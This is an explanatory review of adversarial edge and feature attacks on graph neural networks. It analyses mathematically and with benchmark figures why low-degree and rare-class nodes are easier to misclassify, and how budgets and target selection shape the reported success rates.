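# Adversarial vulnerability of low-degree and rare-class nodes in graph learning, and the defences meant for them

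## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and the two long tails

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some pairs. The nodes might be scientific papers and the edges citations, or the nodes might be bank accounts and the edges payments. The usual task is node classification, in which a few nodes have known labels, such as a paper's research field, and the model predicts the labels of the others. It uses both a node's own features and those of its neighbours, which tends to make it more accurate than a model that ignores the edges. But this also means that an attacker who can add or remove a few edges can sometimes change a predicted label. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2018. Nodes with few neighbours and nodes in rare classes are of particular concern.

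### From neighbours to a label

Much of the research uses citation graphs, and the usual starting point is Cora, a graph of 2,708 machine-learning papers from seven fields. An edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and a paper's features record which words occur in it. In a typical experiment, the model receives the labels of about a tenth of the papers and must predict the rest.

In a small part of such a graph, paper A has citation links only to papers B and C. Each paper has a single feature that runs from 0 (the vocabulary of learning theory) to 1 (the vocabulary of neural networks), and anything above 0.5 counts as a neural-networks paper. A scores 0.4, B 0.9 and C 0.8. A's own score makes it a theory paper, but averaging it with its two neighbours gives (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.7, which classifies it as a neural-networks paper.

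That averaging is aggregation, the step in which a GNN combines the neighbours' representations. The GraphSAGE model, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), first aggregates the neighbours and then attaches the node's own representation to the result. A common variant, which *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) writes out, puts the node into the mean along with its neighbours:

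$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(W \cdot \frac{1}{d_v+1}\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} h_u\Big)$$

Here $h_u$ is the list of numbers representing node $u$, $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $d_v$ is the degree of $v$ (its number of edges). $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function.

The model that attack papers test most often is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). It replaces the equal shares of the mean with a weight for each edge:

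$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}$$

A GCN adds one to each node's degree because it treats every node as its own neighbour. Suppose that B's only edge is the one to A, while C has eleven edges. Then B enters A's sum with weight 1/√(2·3), or about 0.41, and C with 1/√(12·3), or about 0.17. A's own features get 1/3. The low-degree neighbour therefore counts nearly two and a half times as much as the high-degree one. The three weights add up to about 0.91, so this is a weighted sum, not strictly a mean. A GCN usually stacks two such layers, and a node's prediction then depends on everything within two steps of it.

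Summing over a node's neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. The opposite tendency is called heterophily. The model also uses the whole graph in training, including the edges and features of nodes without training labels, so a false edge can distort both the sum for one node and the weights that the model learns for all nodes.

### What an attacker may change, and when

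Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) set out most of the vocabulary that the field still uses in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. A node's classification margin is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. For example, if a node is a paper that scores 0.70 for its true field and 0.20 for the runner-up, its margin is 0.50. The prediction is wrong when the margin is below zero, so an attacker tries to push a node's margin below zero.

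The perturbation budget, Δ, caps the number of changes an attacker can make. Each edge added or removed counts as one change, as does each feature flipped. Studies set Δ by different rules, so a success rate for low-degree nodes means little unless one knows which rule was used. Zügner and colleagues set Δ to the target's degree plus two, reasoning that high-degree nodes are harder to attack. A node with two edges then faces up to four changes, and a node with 50 edges faces up to 52. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) instead used the same budgets of one to five changes for every target. Zügner and colleagues' 2018 attack also had to leave the graph's overall degree distribution almost unchanged, so that a defender would not notice the changes.

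In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has trained on it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the more realistic case for node classification, because the nodes to be classified already take part in training. Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack is aimed at one chosen node, either directly, by changing that node's own edges or features, or indirectly, by changing other nodes that influence it. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph.

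Two methods, one for each goal, recur throughout the later literature. Nettack, from the 2018 paper, trains a simplified GCN as a stand-in for the real model, computes how far each permitted change would lower the target's margin, makes the change that lowers it most, and repeats until the budget runs out. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack that treats the graph as a setting of the training run. It estimates how flipping each possible edge would change the model's error after training, flips the most damaging one, and repeats.

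Metattack's budget is a share of all the edges in the graph. On Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, changing 5% of the edges raised the share of unlabelled papers that a GCN got wrong from 16.6% to 24.5%. About 71% of the changes there were new edges between papers of different classes, a pattern that several defences rely on. Zügner and Günnemann also applied weights trained on the clean graph to a version with a quarter of the edges modified, and accuracy hardly moved. Weights trained on the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one, so Metattack works largely by spoiling the training. If low-degree nodes do worse after Metattack, part of the reason may therefore be bad weights that affect every node, rather than anything about those nodes' own neighbourhoods. Targeted attacks give cleaner evidence of whether a node's neighbourhood makes it vulnerable.

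Both methods are old for this field, but neither is obsolete. When Ngo and colleagues re-ran seven attacks under common conditions, Nettack was the strongest in 36 of 48 evasion settings on homophilous graphs with budgets of two to five. On heterophilous graphs it ranked second from last, so a finding based on Nettack alone should not be assumed to hold for both kinds of graph. Metattack remains a standard global test. For example, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* to inject 25% noisy edges before comparing defences.

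### The graphs behind the numbers

Most of the results come from six graphs. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are citation graphs, and their figures below come from *GraphIP-Bench* (2026). Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of linked Wikipedia pages, with figures from *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021). OGB-arXiv is a much larger citation network of computer-science papers, with size and degree from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020). Edge homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class.

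| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Classes | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 3.9 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,614 | 2.8 | 6 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | about 32 | 5 | 0.28 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | about 83 | 5 | 0.24 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.7 | 40 | 0.70 |

The average degrees of Chameleon and Squirrel are twice the edge count divided by the node count. For OGB-arXiv, *GraphIP-Bench* reports far fewer edges and an average degree of 7.9, so readers may see either that figure or the one in the table. The table's homophily figure for OGB-arXiv comes from *GraphIP-Bench*.

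The two heterophilous graphs in the table are also by far the densest, so results on this set cannot separate the effect of heterophily from that of density.

Chameleon and Squirrel have a second problem. Platonov and colleagues showed, in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023), that both contain many duplicate nodes, so copies of the same page can appear in both the training set and the test set. Removing the duplicates drastically changed which models performed best. According to *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), the cleaned Squirrel has 2,223 nodes and 46,998 edges, which lowers its average degree to about 42. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) still reports its main results on the unfiltered graphs and puts the filtered ones in a separate table. Ngo and colleagues also list the node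 counts of the unfiltered graphs.

Many attack studies on citation graphs keep only the largest connected component, the biggest piece of the graph within which every node can reach every other. When Fang and colleagues did this to Citeseer, it shrank from 3,327 papers to 2,100 and its average degree rose to about 3.5. The discarded papers sit in small fragments and mostly have very few edges, so research on poorly connected nodes has left out many of those with the fewest connections.

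### Two tails, not one

In most real graphs, a few nodes have many edges, while a large number have very few and form the long tail of degree. Classes are similarly skewed, with a few large ones and many small ones that form the long tail of class size. *A Survey of Imbalanced Learning on Graphs* (2023) treats the two separately, as structure imbalance and class imbalance. They are separate properties because the first concerns a node's position in the graph and the second concerns its label.

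A node can be in either tail, in both, or in neither. Fraud is the standard example of a rare class, since fraudulent transactions are scarce compared with legitimate ones (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*). A fraudulent account that trades with hundreds of others belongs to a rare class but has a high degree. A neural networks paper with a single citation link has a low degree but belongs to a common class, because the field is large. A new fraudulent account that has made only one transfer is in both tails, and a highly cited neural networks paper is in neither.

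In *LTE4G*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2022) sorted nodes this way into four groups. They followed earlier work in defining low-degree nodes as those with five edges or fewer, a cut-off Fang and colleagues also use. No such convention exists for class size. Yun and colleagues ranked the classes by size and treated the share that counts as large as a setting to tune, from 10% to 90%. Studies therefore agree roughly on which nodes are low-degree but not on which classes are rare. The two tails also differ in size. On a graph like Cora, most nodes have five edges or fewer, whereas small classes contain few nodes almost by definition.

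Some graph datasets have naturally rare classes, while others are made imbalanced for testing. Cora-Full, an extended Cora with 19,793 papers in 70 classes, is naturally skewed. Its ten largest classes have about eleven times as many training nodes as its ten smallest. Other tests create the skew by withholding labels. In one of the harsher settings in *LTE4G*, two of Cora's classes have 20 labelled papers each and the other five have one each, but all the unlabelled papers from those five classes remain in the graph. A third method, used for Cora-LT, shrinks the small classes further by deleting their low-degree nodes. This leaves the rare classes better connected than before, so Cora-LT is poorly suited to separating the effects of class rarity and low degree.

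Even without an attack, accuracy is lower in both tails, but which tail lowers it more depends on the graph. Yun and colleagues found that high-degree nodes did better than low-degree nodes within both large and small classes. On Cora, high-degree nodes in small classes also did better than low-degree nodes in large classes, but on Cora-Full they did worse, so results for one tail should not be assumed to hold for the other.

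But these accuracies were measured on clean graphs, and a node that is hard to classify is not necessarily easy to attack. A better measure of vulnerability is the misclassification rate, which is the share of attacked nodes, all classified correctly beforehand, whose predictions become wrong. If a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 nodes in one group and 70 of 100 in another, and an attack reduces those counts to 45 and 35, the misclassification rate is 50% for both groups. The second group is harder to classify, but no easier to attack.

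Even that measure is ambiguous, because two correctly classified nodes can have very different margins, such as 0.6 and 0.05. If the nodes in a tail have smaller margins, an attacker can flip them with fewer changes, and their vulnerability is partly due to their being hard to classify. If they flip more easily than other nodes with equal margins, something about their position in the graph must be responsible. The question for each tail is therefore whether membership makes a node easier to push across the decision boundary, or only harder to classify correctly in the first place.

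## How one false edge moves a node with few neighbours

The claim that low-degree nodes are easier to attack, and not only harder to classify, depends on three premises. The first is that each neighbour of a low-degree node makes up a large part of the average, which follows from arithmetic. The second is that the attacker can change a fixed number of edges whatever the target's degree, an assumption that many experiments do not make. The third is that correctly classified low-degree nodes do not have margins wide enough to cancel the disadvantage, which has to be measured.

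### When a mean changes sign

Suppose there are only two classes, and that a positive score stands for a node's true class and a negative score for the wrong one. A node of degree $d$ counts towards its own average, so the average has $d+1$ inputs. Call its value $m$, and let $m$ be above zero, so that the model gets the node right. An attacker now adds $k$ false neighbours, each with a score of $-a$. The new average is

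$$\frac{(d+1)m - ka}{d+1+k}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the prediction flips when the numerator falls below zero:

$$k > \frac{(d+1)m}{a}$$

With $m = 0.4$ and $a = 1$, the two inputs of a degree-1 node add up to 0.8. One false neighbour brings the sum to −0.2 and the average over three inputs to −0.07. The eleven inputs of a degree-10 node add up to 4.4. Four false neighbours reduce that sum to 0.4, and it takes a fifth false neighbour to make it negative.

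| Degree | Sum of inputs | False edges needed | False share of inputs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5 | 31% |
| 50 | 20.4 | 21 | 29% |

The last column of the table is nearly constant because any node flips once false neighbours make up more than $m/(m+a)$ of its inputs, which is about 29% here. The small differences come from rounding up to whole edges. Low-degree nodes are therefore no more fragile than others as a share of the neighbourhood, but they are easier to attack because it takes fewer false edges to reach that share.

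Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, proved a version of this for a one-layer GCN on a homophilous graph, assuming that every false edge carries the same amount of noise. They explain the result by the edge weights, because each neighbour contributes less as the target's degree rises. This is true, but the weights of the true neighbours shrink by the same factor as the weight of the false one, so a high-degree node is protected by the number of its true neighbours. In the proof, the true inputs together outweigh one false neighbour by a factor proportional to the number of inputs.

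The worked example gets the direction right but overstates the model's robustness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, then tried every possible single-edge change at every node. Adding one edge could change the prediction for about 80% of the nodes in Cora and 85% in Citeseer. One of these Cora nodes had twelve edges and a two-step neighbourhood made up entirely of its own class. With $m = 0.4$ and $a = 1$, such a node should withstand five false edges. For one false edge to change the prediction under a plain mean, the false neighbour's score would have to be more than 13 times the node's average. A mean doesn't limit the size of its inputs, so it has the lowest possible breakdown point, and some defences replace it for this reason.

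### Who sets the budget

The number of false edges needed to flip a node matters only if the attacker's budget is tight. Zügner and colleagues set the budget at the node's degree plus two, which is more than enough to flip every node in the table. Their measured results also varied little with degree. Accuracy after the attack was below 1% for nodes with up to ten edges and only 5% for nodes with more than 100.

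Fang and colleagues set the budget equal to the target's degree, as did *GUARD* (2022), a paper on defending GNNs. In the averaging model, this rule reverses the expected result and makes low-degree nodes safer. A degree-1 node gets one false edge and flips only if $m$ is below $0.5a$, whereas a degree-10 node gets ten and flips if $m$ is below $0.91a$. This happens because the degree-1 node's own features make up half of its average, and the attacker has only one edge to outweigh them.

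*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) allowed a larger budget, the node's degree plus three changes, and found low-degree nodes easier to misclassify, though its attack also succeeded against high-degree ones. It attacked node embeddings, which are representations learned from the graph without labels, so it is only a loose test of the argument about GNN averages. *Cluster Attack* (2021) used a fixed budget that did not grow with degree. It found that victim nodes with more neighbours generally resisted better, and conjectured that the cause was the dilution the formula describes.

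Which rule is realistic depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker who pays for each fake transaction or follower has a budget counted in edges, and low-degree targets cost less to attack. An attacker who mainly fears being noticed may have a budget closer to a share of the target's degree, since three new links stand out on an account that had one. Low degree gives this second attacker little or no advantage.

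### How wide the margins would have to be

Wide enough margins could in principle make up for a low-degree node's lack of neighbours. But to withstand as much as the degree-10 node in the example, a degree-1 node would need an average score of 2.2 instead of 0.4, which is impossible if scores cannot exceed 1. The premise about margins is therefore easy to satisfy, because low-degree nodes could have somewhat higher average scores than high-degree ones and still be misclassified after fewer false edges.

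*WATS* (2025), which proposes a method for correcting the confidence levels that GNNs report, found that confidence tends to rise with degree and that models are underconfident about low-degree nodes, classifying them correctly more often than the stated probabilities imply. Models therefore classify many low-degree nodes correctly, but by a narrow margin. The gap between accuracy and confidence at low degree is wider on Citeseer than on PubMed. Margins can also be narrow for reasons unrelated to degree, such as a model's bias towards common classes.

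The flip condition depends on the product of degree and margin, so each should help predict which nodes' predictions will change, even when the other is known. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) tested this by attacking a graph and then trying to identify the nodes whose predictions had changed. Using degree and classification margin together worked best in most cases. Degree therefore added information that the margin lacked, which suggests that low-degree nodes are vulnerable partly for reasons other than being hard to classify.

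### Small samples mislead

A second mechanism works without an attacker: a node's neighbours are a sample of its surroundings, and small samples are more often unrepresentative than large ones. Suppose that each neighbour shares the node's class with probability 0.8, close to the edge homophily of Cora, and that the model follows the majority of the neighbours. The majority is wrong with probability 0.20 at degree 1, 0.10 at degree 3 and 0.02 at degree 9.

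The same noise that makes low-degree nodes harder to classify also leaves more of their correct majorities close. Two false neighbours are enough to overturn every correct vote at degree 1, about 43% at degree 3, and about 7% at degree 9. Correct votes at degree 1 are the easiest to overturn even though they are unanimous and so have the widest possible margin as a share of the vote.

The example assumes that neighbours' classes are independent of one another, and in real graphs they are not. A paper on the border between two fields tends to cite both, however many papers it cites. Errors should therefore fall more slowly with degree than they do in the example.

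### The theory of degree bias

Researchers call the lower accuracy of GNNs on low-degree nodes degree bias, and most of the theory about it concerns clean graphs. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers on the subject and found eleven different explanations, some of them contradictory and many never rigorously checked. They then derived a bound of their own. The probability that the model prefers a given wrong class to the true one is at most

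$$\frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{(\text{expected lead of the true class})^2}{\text{variance of that lead}}$$

In the theory, the graph and labels are fixed, and the nodes' features are drawn at random from a separate distribution for each class. The bound holds only if the model is right on average. The model errs at most 20% of the time if the expected lead is twice its standard deviation ($R = 4$), and at most 50% of the time if the two are equal.

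$R$ increases with two properties of a neighbourhood. The first is how strongly the surrounding nodes point to the true class, which depends on homophily and on how many of them had labels in training. The second is diversity, which Subramonian and colleagues measure by how rarely two random walks from the node end in the same place. In a one-layer model, the diversity term for a node of degree $d$ is $1/(1/d + 1)$, which is 0.5 at degree 1, 0.91 at degree 10, and always below 1. Diversity alone can therefore at most double the guaranteed value of $R$, because adding neighbours doesn't average away the noise in the node's own features.

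A linear model misclassifies low-degree nodes more often than high-degree nodes with similar homophily under both equal and GCN-style edge weights, but the form of this degree bias differs. With equal weights, both groups lie at the same average distance from the decision boundary, but the low-degree nodes scatter more widely around that average. With GCN-style weights, the low-degree nodes scatter less but lie closer to the boundary, because the size of a node's representation grows roughly with the square root of its degree.

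A GCN sums a node's $d+1$ inputs and in effect divides by $\sqrt{d+1}$, where a mean divides by $d+1$, so agreement among many neighbours produces a larger score. Low-degree nodes therefore have narrower margins in a GCN because they have fewer neighbours. The flip condition already accounts for this disadvantage, so the narrower margins should not be counted as a further weakness.

Of the explanations in the survey, the theory supports the most common one, which more than half of the papers give: the neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes hold too little information, or information that is too noisy. It also supports the ideas that high-degree nodes have more links to labelled nodes and more neighbours of their own class. Subramonian and colleagues doubt three others:

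- Some papers blame the growing influence of high-degree nodes as a GNN gets more layers. But the bias already appears in models with three layers.
- Another explanation is that GNNs cannot always give nodes of different degrees distinct representations. Yet with enough training, the models reached their maximum possible training accuracy, often close to 100%.
- A third points to the higher variance of high-degree representations. This variance is real under GCN-style weights, but the expected lead grows with it, so it does not cause the bias.

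Training has a smaller effect. With GCN-style weights, the upper limit on how much one training step can change a node's loss grows with the square root of the node's degree, so the model learns low-degree nodes more slowly. This difference in speed matters most when training stops early.

These theorems cover simplified linear models and don't include an attacker. They put an upper bound on the error rate but don't show that low-degree nodes reach it. They are still a reason to expect correct predictions for low-degree nodes to be less secure, even before anyone alters the graph.

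### The other end of the false edge

In a GCN, the effect of a false edge also depends on the degree of the node at the other end. Suppose an attacker links a degree-1 target to another degree-1 node. Each now has two edges plus a self-loop, so the new edge has weight 1/√(3·3), or about 0.33, the same weight as the target's own features. If the attacker instead links the target to a hub with 100 edges, the weight is 1/√(3·102), or about 0.06.

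This also helps explain how one edge could change the predicted class of the degree-12 node in Cora. A new edge from such a node to a degree-1 node has weight 0.15, while the node's own features have weight 0.07.

Attacks often choose low-degree nodes as false neighbours. *GUARD* counted how often various attacks on Cora and PubMed picked each node, and most of the 500 nodes picked most often had a degree of two or less. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the chosen nodes had an average degree between 1.15 and 1.94, compared with 3.48 to 4.50 for the graphs as a whole. Their result is partly due to the design of their attacks, which first shortlist candidates by a score that falls as the candidate's degree rises.

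*Structack* (2021) avoided this problem by adding edges at random. It sorted nodes into ten groups by degree, added 5% more edges between random members of two groups, and trained a GCN on the result. Edges between low-degree nodes did more damage than edges between high-degree ones. But an edge between two low-degree nodes can harm either one, so the experiment cannot show whether low-degree nodes are more vulnerable to false edges or do more harm as false neighbours.

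There is some evidence against the pattern. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared attacked edges with original ones on ten structural measures, including degree, and the attacked edges generally scored higher. It highlighted measures of centrality, such as how many shortest paths run through a node or an edge. A false edge between distant parts of a graph creates a shortcut, so it would score highly on these measures even if both its ends had few other edges. The higher degree scores are harder to reconcile with the pattern.

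*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found a clear exception to the preference for low-degree false neighbours. Its attacks on SVD-GCN, a defence that keeps only the dominant patterns in the graph's connections, linked very high-degree nodes, probably because these hubs shape those patterns. This preference therefore depends on how a model weights its edges, and an attacker facing a different model may do better with hubs.

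A GCN gives an edge from a hub a low weight, but with two layers that weight overstates how much less a hub moves the target than a low-degree false neighbour does. By the second layer, the hub has summed its own neighbours' values, and this sum grows with the square root of the hub's degree, offsetting the edge's low weight. Suppose that a degree-1 target and its only neighbour, which has no other edges, both score 0.4. The false neighbour and all the nodes attached to it score −1, and each attached node has four edges. In a linear two-layer GCN, the target's final score is then about −0.02 whether the false neighbour already had one edge or 100.

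The hub has less effect on the target when its neighbours' scores are mixed. If a fifth of them score 0.4 instead of −1, the target's score stays positive, at about 0.05. Few hubs have neighbours of only one class, whereas an attacker can search through hundreds of low-degree nodes for one whose single neighbour is of the same class. That may be why attacks tend to use low-degree nodes even against two-layer models. Fang and colleagues also found that their attacks tended to choose nodes the model classified with high confidence, which fits this explanation.

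Graph classification, where the model labels a whole graph, shows a similar pattern. In one case from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), each graph represented the spread of a news story on Twitter. The malicious nodes almost never attached to the original tweet, but to peripheral nodes. The paper notes that this could have gone the other way, because a change at a hub spreads to more nodes and a graph classifier combines all of them.

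### Deleting edges and changing features

To flip the node in the averaging model, an attacker has to reduce the sum of its inputs by more than $(d+1)m$. The attacker can add false neighbours, delete true ones or change features. Deleting a true neighbour with score $s$ reduces the sum by $s$, and changing a node's features reduces it by the drop in that node's score. All three attacks need a smaller reduction when the node has few neighbours.

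Deleting edges is usually weaker than adding them, because it only removes inputs and cannot introduce misleading ones. If the remaining inputs still favour the true class, the prediction holds. In the citation example at the start, deleting paper A's edge to its neighbour C lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.65, which is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the label does not change. If the attacker also deletes the edge to B, only A's own score of 0.4 remains, and the model labels A a theory paper.

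In the exhaustive test by Chen and colleagues, deleting one edge changed the prediction for about 14% of nodes. Allowing deletions as well as additions changed the predictions of no more nodes than additions alone. Deletions still matter to an attacker who can make more than one change. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found them much more important in targeted attacks than in global ones.

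Feature changes are also diluted as a node gains neighbours. In a plain average, a node's own features make up half of the total at degree 1 and one eleventh at degree 10. In Nettack's simplified two-layer model, the effect of changing one word at a nearby node is that node's total influence on the target multiplied by the word's weight for the rival class minus its weight for the true class. Zügner and colleagues found that edge changes moved the target further than feature changes did, and that combining the two worked best, needing about three changes on average. Edge changes probably have more effect because a false edge brings in another paper's entire vocabulary, while flipping a feature changes one word among more than a thousand.

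### What a second layer adds

A second layer makes indirect attacks possible. Chen and colleagues describe these as a cascading failure, in which false edges first corrupt a neighbour's representation and the error then spreads to the node.

In another example with equal weights, a degree-1 target and its only neighbour both score 0.4, and the neighbour has no other edges. One false edge at the target flips it if the false neighbour and its own single neighbour both score −1. An attacker who can only add edges to the true neighbour needs three false edges. Low degree also makes a node more exposed to attacks through a neighbour, since that one neighbour supplies half of the target's second average. At degree 10, driving one neighbour to −1 after the first layer would still leave the target at about 0.27.

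Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* that, for a two-layer linear model on a homophilous graph, changes to the target's own edges do more harm than changes further away. When Zügner and colleagues attacked a GCN on the Cora-ML graph, it still classified 1% of targets correctly after direct attacks and 67% after indirect ones.

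Zhu and colleagues also proved that giving more weight to a node's own representation reduces the damage. In a plain mean, a false edge adds a wrong score and also reduces the weight of the node's own, which for a degree-1 node falls from a half to a third. A model that fixed this weight at one half would give the node in the first example a score of 0.05 after one false edge, whereas the plain mean gives −0.07. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from the neighbours' average, was the most resistant of the four undefended models that Ngo and colleagues tested on homophilous graphs, though the models also differ in other ways.

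Heterophily makes it harder to predict which false edges do harm, but less so for low-degree targets. In the model that Zhu and colleagues analysed, a new neighbour of a different class is always the harmful kind if the target's degree is no more than the number of classes minus two. In Chameleon and Squirrel, which have five classes, this covers targets with up to three edges.

When the target has ten edges, the harmful false edge can instead be one to a node of the target's own class, because that node also brings in the average of its own neighbours, most of which belong to other classes. This can happen only if the false neighbour has at least seven edges and homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that are in its class, is very low. If the false neighbour has 30 edges, homophily must be below 10%. With five classes, the limit is always below 20%, and average homophily in both Chameleon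 and Squirrel is higher than that.

High degree also offers less protection on heterophilous graphs. In the flip condition, a node with 80 neighbours of mixed classes may have a very small $m$ because its inputs largely cancel out, so one false edge can be enough to flip its prediction. This would fit Ngo and colleagues' result that single-change attacks succeeded more often on the two heterophilous graphs (34%) than on the homophilous ones (28%), even though nodes in the heterophilous graphs have many times more edges. Subramonian and colleagues likewise found no consistent accuracy advantage for high-degree nodes on Chameleon and Squirrel.

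## What attack experiments find at each degree

The largest test of whether low-degree nodes are easier to attack is the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. It covers seven attacks and six graphs in more than 453,000 training runs, about 354,000 of which served only to choose settings for the models. Its main advantage here is its choice of targets, which in each run were 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest, the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and ten at random. Every target faced the same budgets of one to five changes, so high-degree nodes did not face larger attacks than low-degree ones.

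### Success rates from one edge to fifteen

Ngo and colleagues also reported the misclassification rate at each degree from 1 to 15 for Cora and Citeseer. The rates below are averages over three evasion attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD) and four undefended models. The ± values are the reported spread.

| Degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% ± 13 | 84% ± 13 |
| 2 | 84% ± 15 | 83% ± 9 |
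| 3 | 79% ± 12 | 71% ± 14 |
| 5 | 61% ± 16 | 47% ± 15 |
| 7 | 50% ± 28 | 31% ± 14 |
| 9 | 29% ± 27 | 12% ± 14 |
| 10 | 31% ± 29 | 35% ± 30 |
| 12 | 47% ± 41 | 19% ± 21 |
| 14 | 6% ± 16 | 0% ± 0 |
| 15 | 18% ± 24 | 1% ± 4 |

The original table has a percentage heading but lists fractions, so its 0.88 means 88%. It also omits the attack budget, which was probably close to five changes per target, judging by the benchmark's other results. In those, the same three attacks flipped about 27% of all Cora targets with one change per target and about 60% with five. The rates above exceed 60% at every degree up to five, and most Cora nodes have five edges or fewer.

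That is a very large budget for a degree-1 node, which can end up with five false neighbours and one true one. Its old label may then no longer be correct. Even so, 12% of the degree-1 targets on Cora survived. One likely reason is that the changes were planned on a stand-in model, and changes that fool one model do not always fool another.

The decline with degree roughly matches the averaging model in the previous section. If a node's average score is 0.4 and each false neighbour scores −1, five false edges flip every node with up to eleven edges and none with more. The measured rates fall gradually instead of all at once, as expected if nodes of the same degree have different margins, but they are low by degree 14 on both graphs.

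Between degrees 9 and 13 the rates are erratic. On Cora the rate rises from 29% at degree 9 to 47% at degree 12, with spreads about as large as the averages. Ngo and colleagues suggest that local structure and model bias interact with degree. Chance alone might explain the pattern, because picking targets from both extremes of degree leaves few in between, so one unusual node can change the rate a lot.

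The selection rule also makes the rows hard to compare exactly. Many degree-1 targets were chosen for their degree, while targets with three to eight edges were more often chosen because their margins were unusually wide or narrow. This could shift the rate at any one degree by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 6%.

The benchmark also tested feature-changing versions of five attacks. Low-degree nodes were again much more vulnerable, with a success rate of 94.85% against them and 11.92% against high-degree nodes. This fits the idea that a node's own features count for less as it gains neighbours. However, the overall success rates are almost the same as for the edge attacks. For example, with one change against a GCN on Cora, Nettack flipped 29.3% of targets in the feature version and 29.6% in the edge version. This is odd because earlier work found that changing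 a feature affects a target less than changing an edge. If the feature versions could also change edges, the gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes is mostly further evidence about edge changes.

### How the choice of targets changes the result

Most earlier attack papers followed the Nettack paper's rule and targeted the ten correctly classified nodes with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 at random. High-degree nodes are scarce, so this rule seldom picks them. Ngo and colleagues found that adding targets chosen by degree lowered attack success by 9.8 percentage points on average, with drops of about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. The largest drop they highlight was 26 points, for PR-BCD with three changes against a GCN on PubMed.

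Their rule adds both low-degree and high-degree targets, but the high-degree ones lower the success rate more than the low-degree ones raise it, because a typical target already has few edges. Suppose an attack flips 67% of targets chosen under the old rule, 88% of the lowest-degree nodes and 5% of the highest-degree ones. In a sample of 30 targets chosen under the old rule and ten from each extreme, it would flip (20.1 + 8.8 + 0.5)/50, or about 59%. Compared with ten ordinary targets, the ten low-degree ones add about two successes and the ten high-degree ones remove about six.

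Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate both the power of attacks and the fragility of GNNs. This is a fair criticism of claims about well-connected nodes, since poisoning attacks on undefended models flipped only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets in the three homophilous graphs. But the new rule gives a biased picture of the average node because it overweights hubs. The ten highest-degree nodes make up less than 0.4% of Cora but a fifth of the targets.

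A purely random sample would estimate the average node's vulnerability better than either rule. It would be less useful to someone who wants to protect a few prominent accounts or is worried about the long tail of the degree distribution. No single success rate suits all these purposes, which is a good reason to report success by degree.

The benchmark's table covers only two citation graphs, and its comparison between groups of targets adds only PubMed. Neither includes Chameleon or Squirrel, which are heterophilous. High degree may protect nodes less on such graphs, as the previous section explained.

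### The smallest budget that works

Success rates depend on the budget, the number of edge changes that the experimenter allows. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by looking for the smallest number of edge changes that would flip each node's predicted class. Their method, MiBTack, searches for the most damaging changes to the target's own edges within a trial budget. It lowers the budget if those changes flip the prediction and raises it if they don't, repeating this until it settles on a small budget that works.

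The attacker in these tests knows the trained model's weights, which makes it stronger than the attacker in the benchmark. Even so, the tests give only an upper limit on the number of changes needed, because a better search might find a smaller set.

On Cora, 330 edge changes were enough to make a GCN misclassify all 250 randomly chosen targets, an average of about 1.3 per target. The sample could include nodes that the GCN already misclassified, so some targets probably needed no changes. If a fifth needed none, the rest needed an average of about 1.65 each. Either way, changing one or two edges was enough to change the predicted label of most of these nodes.

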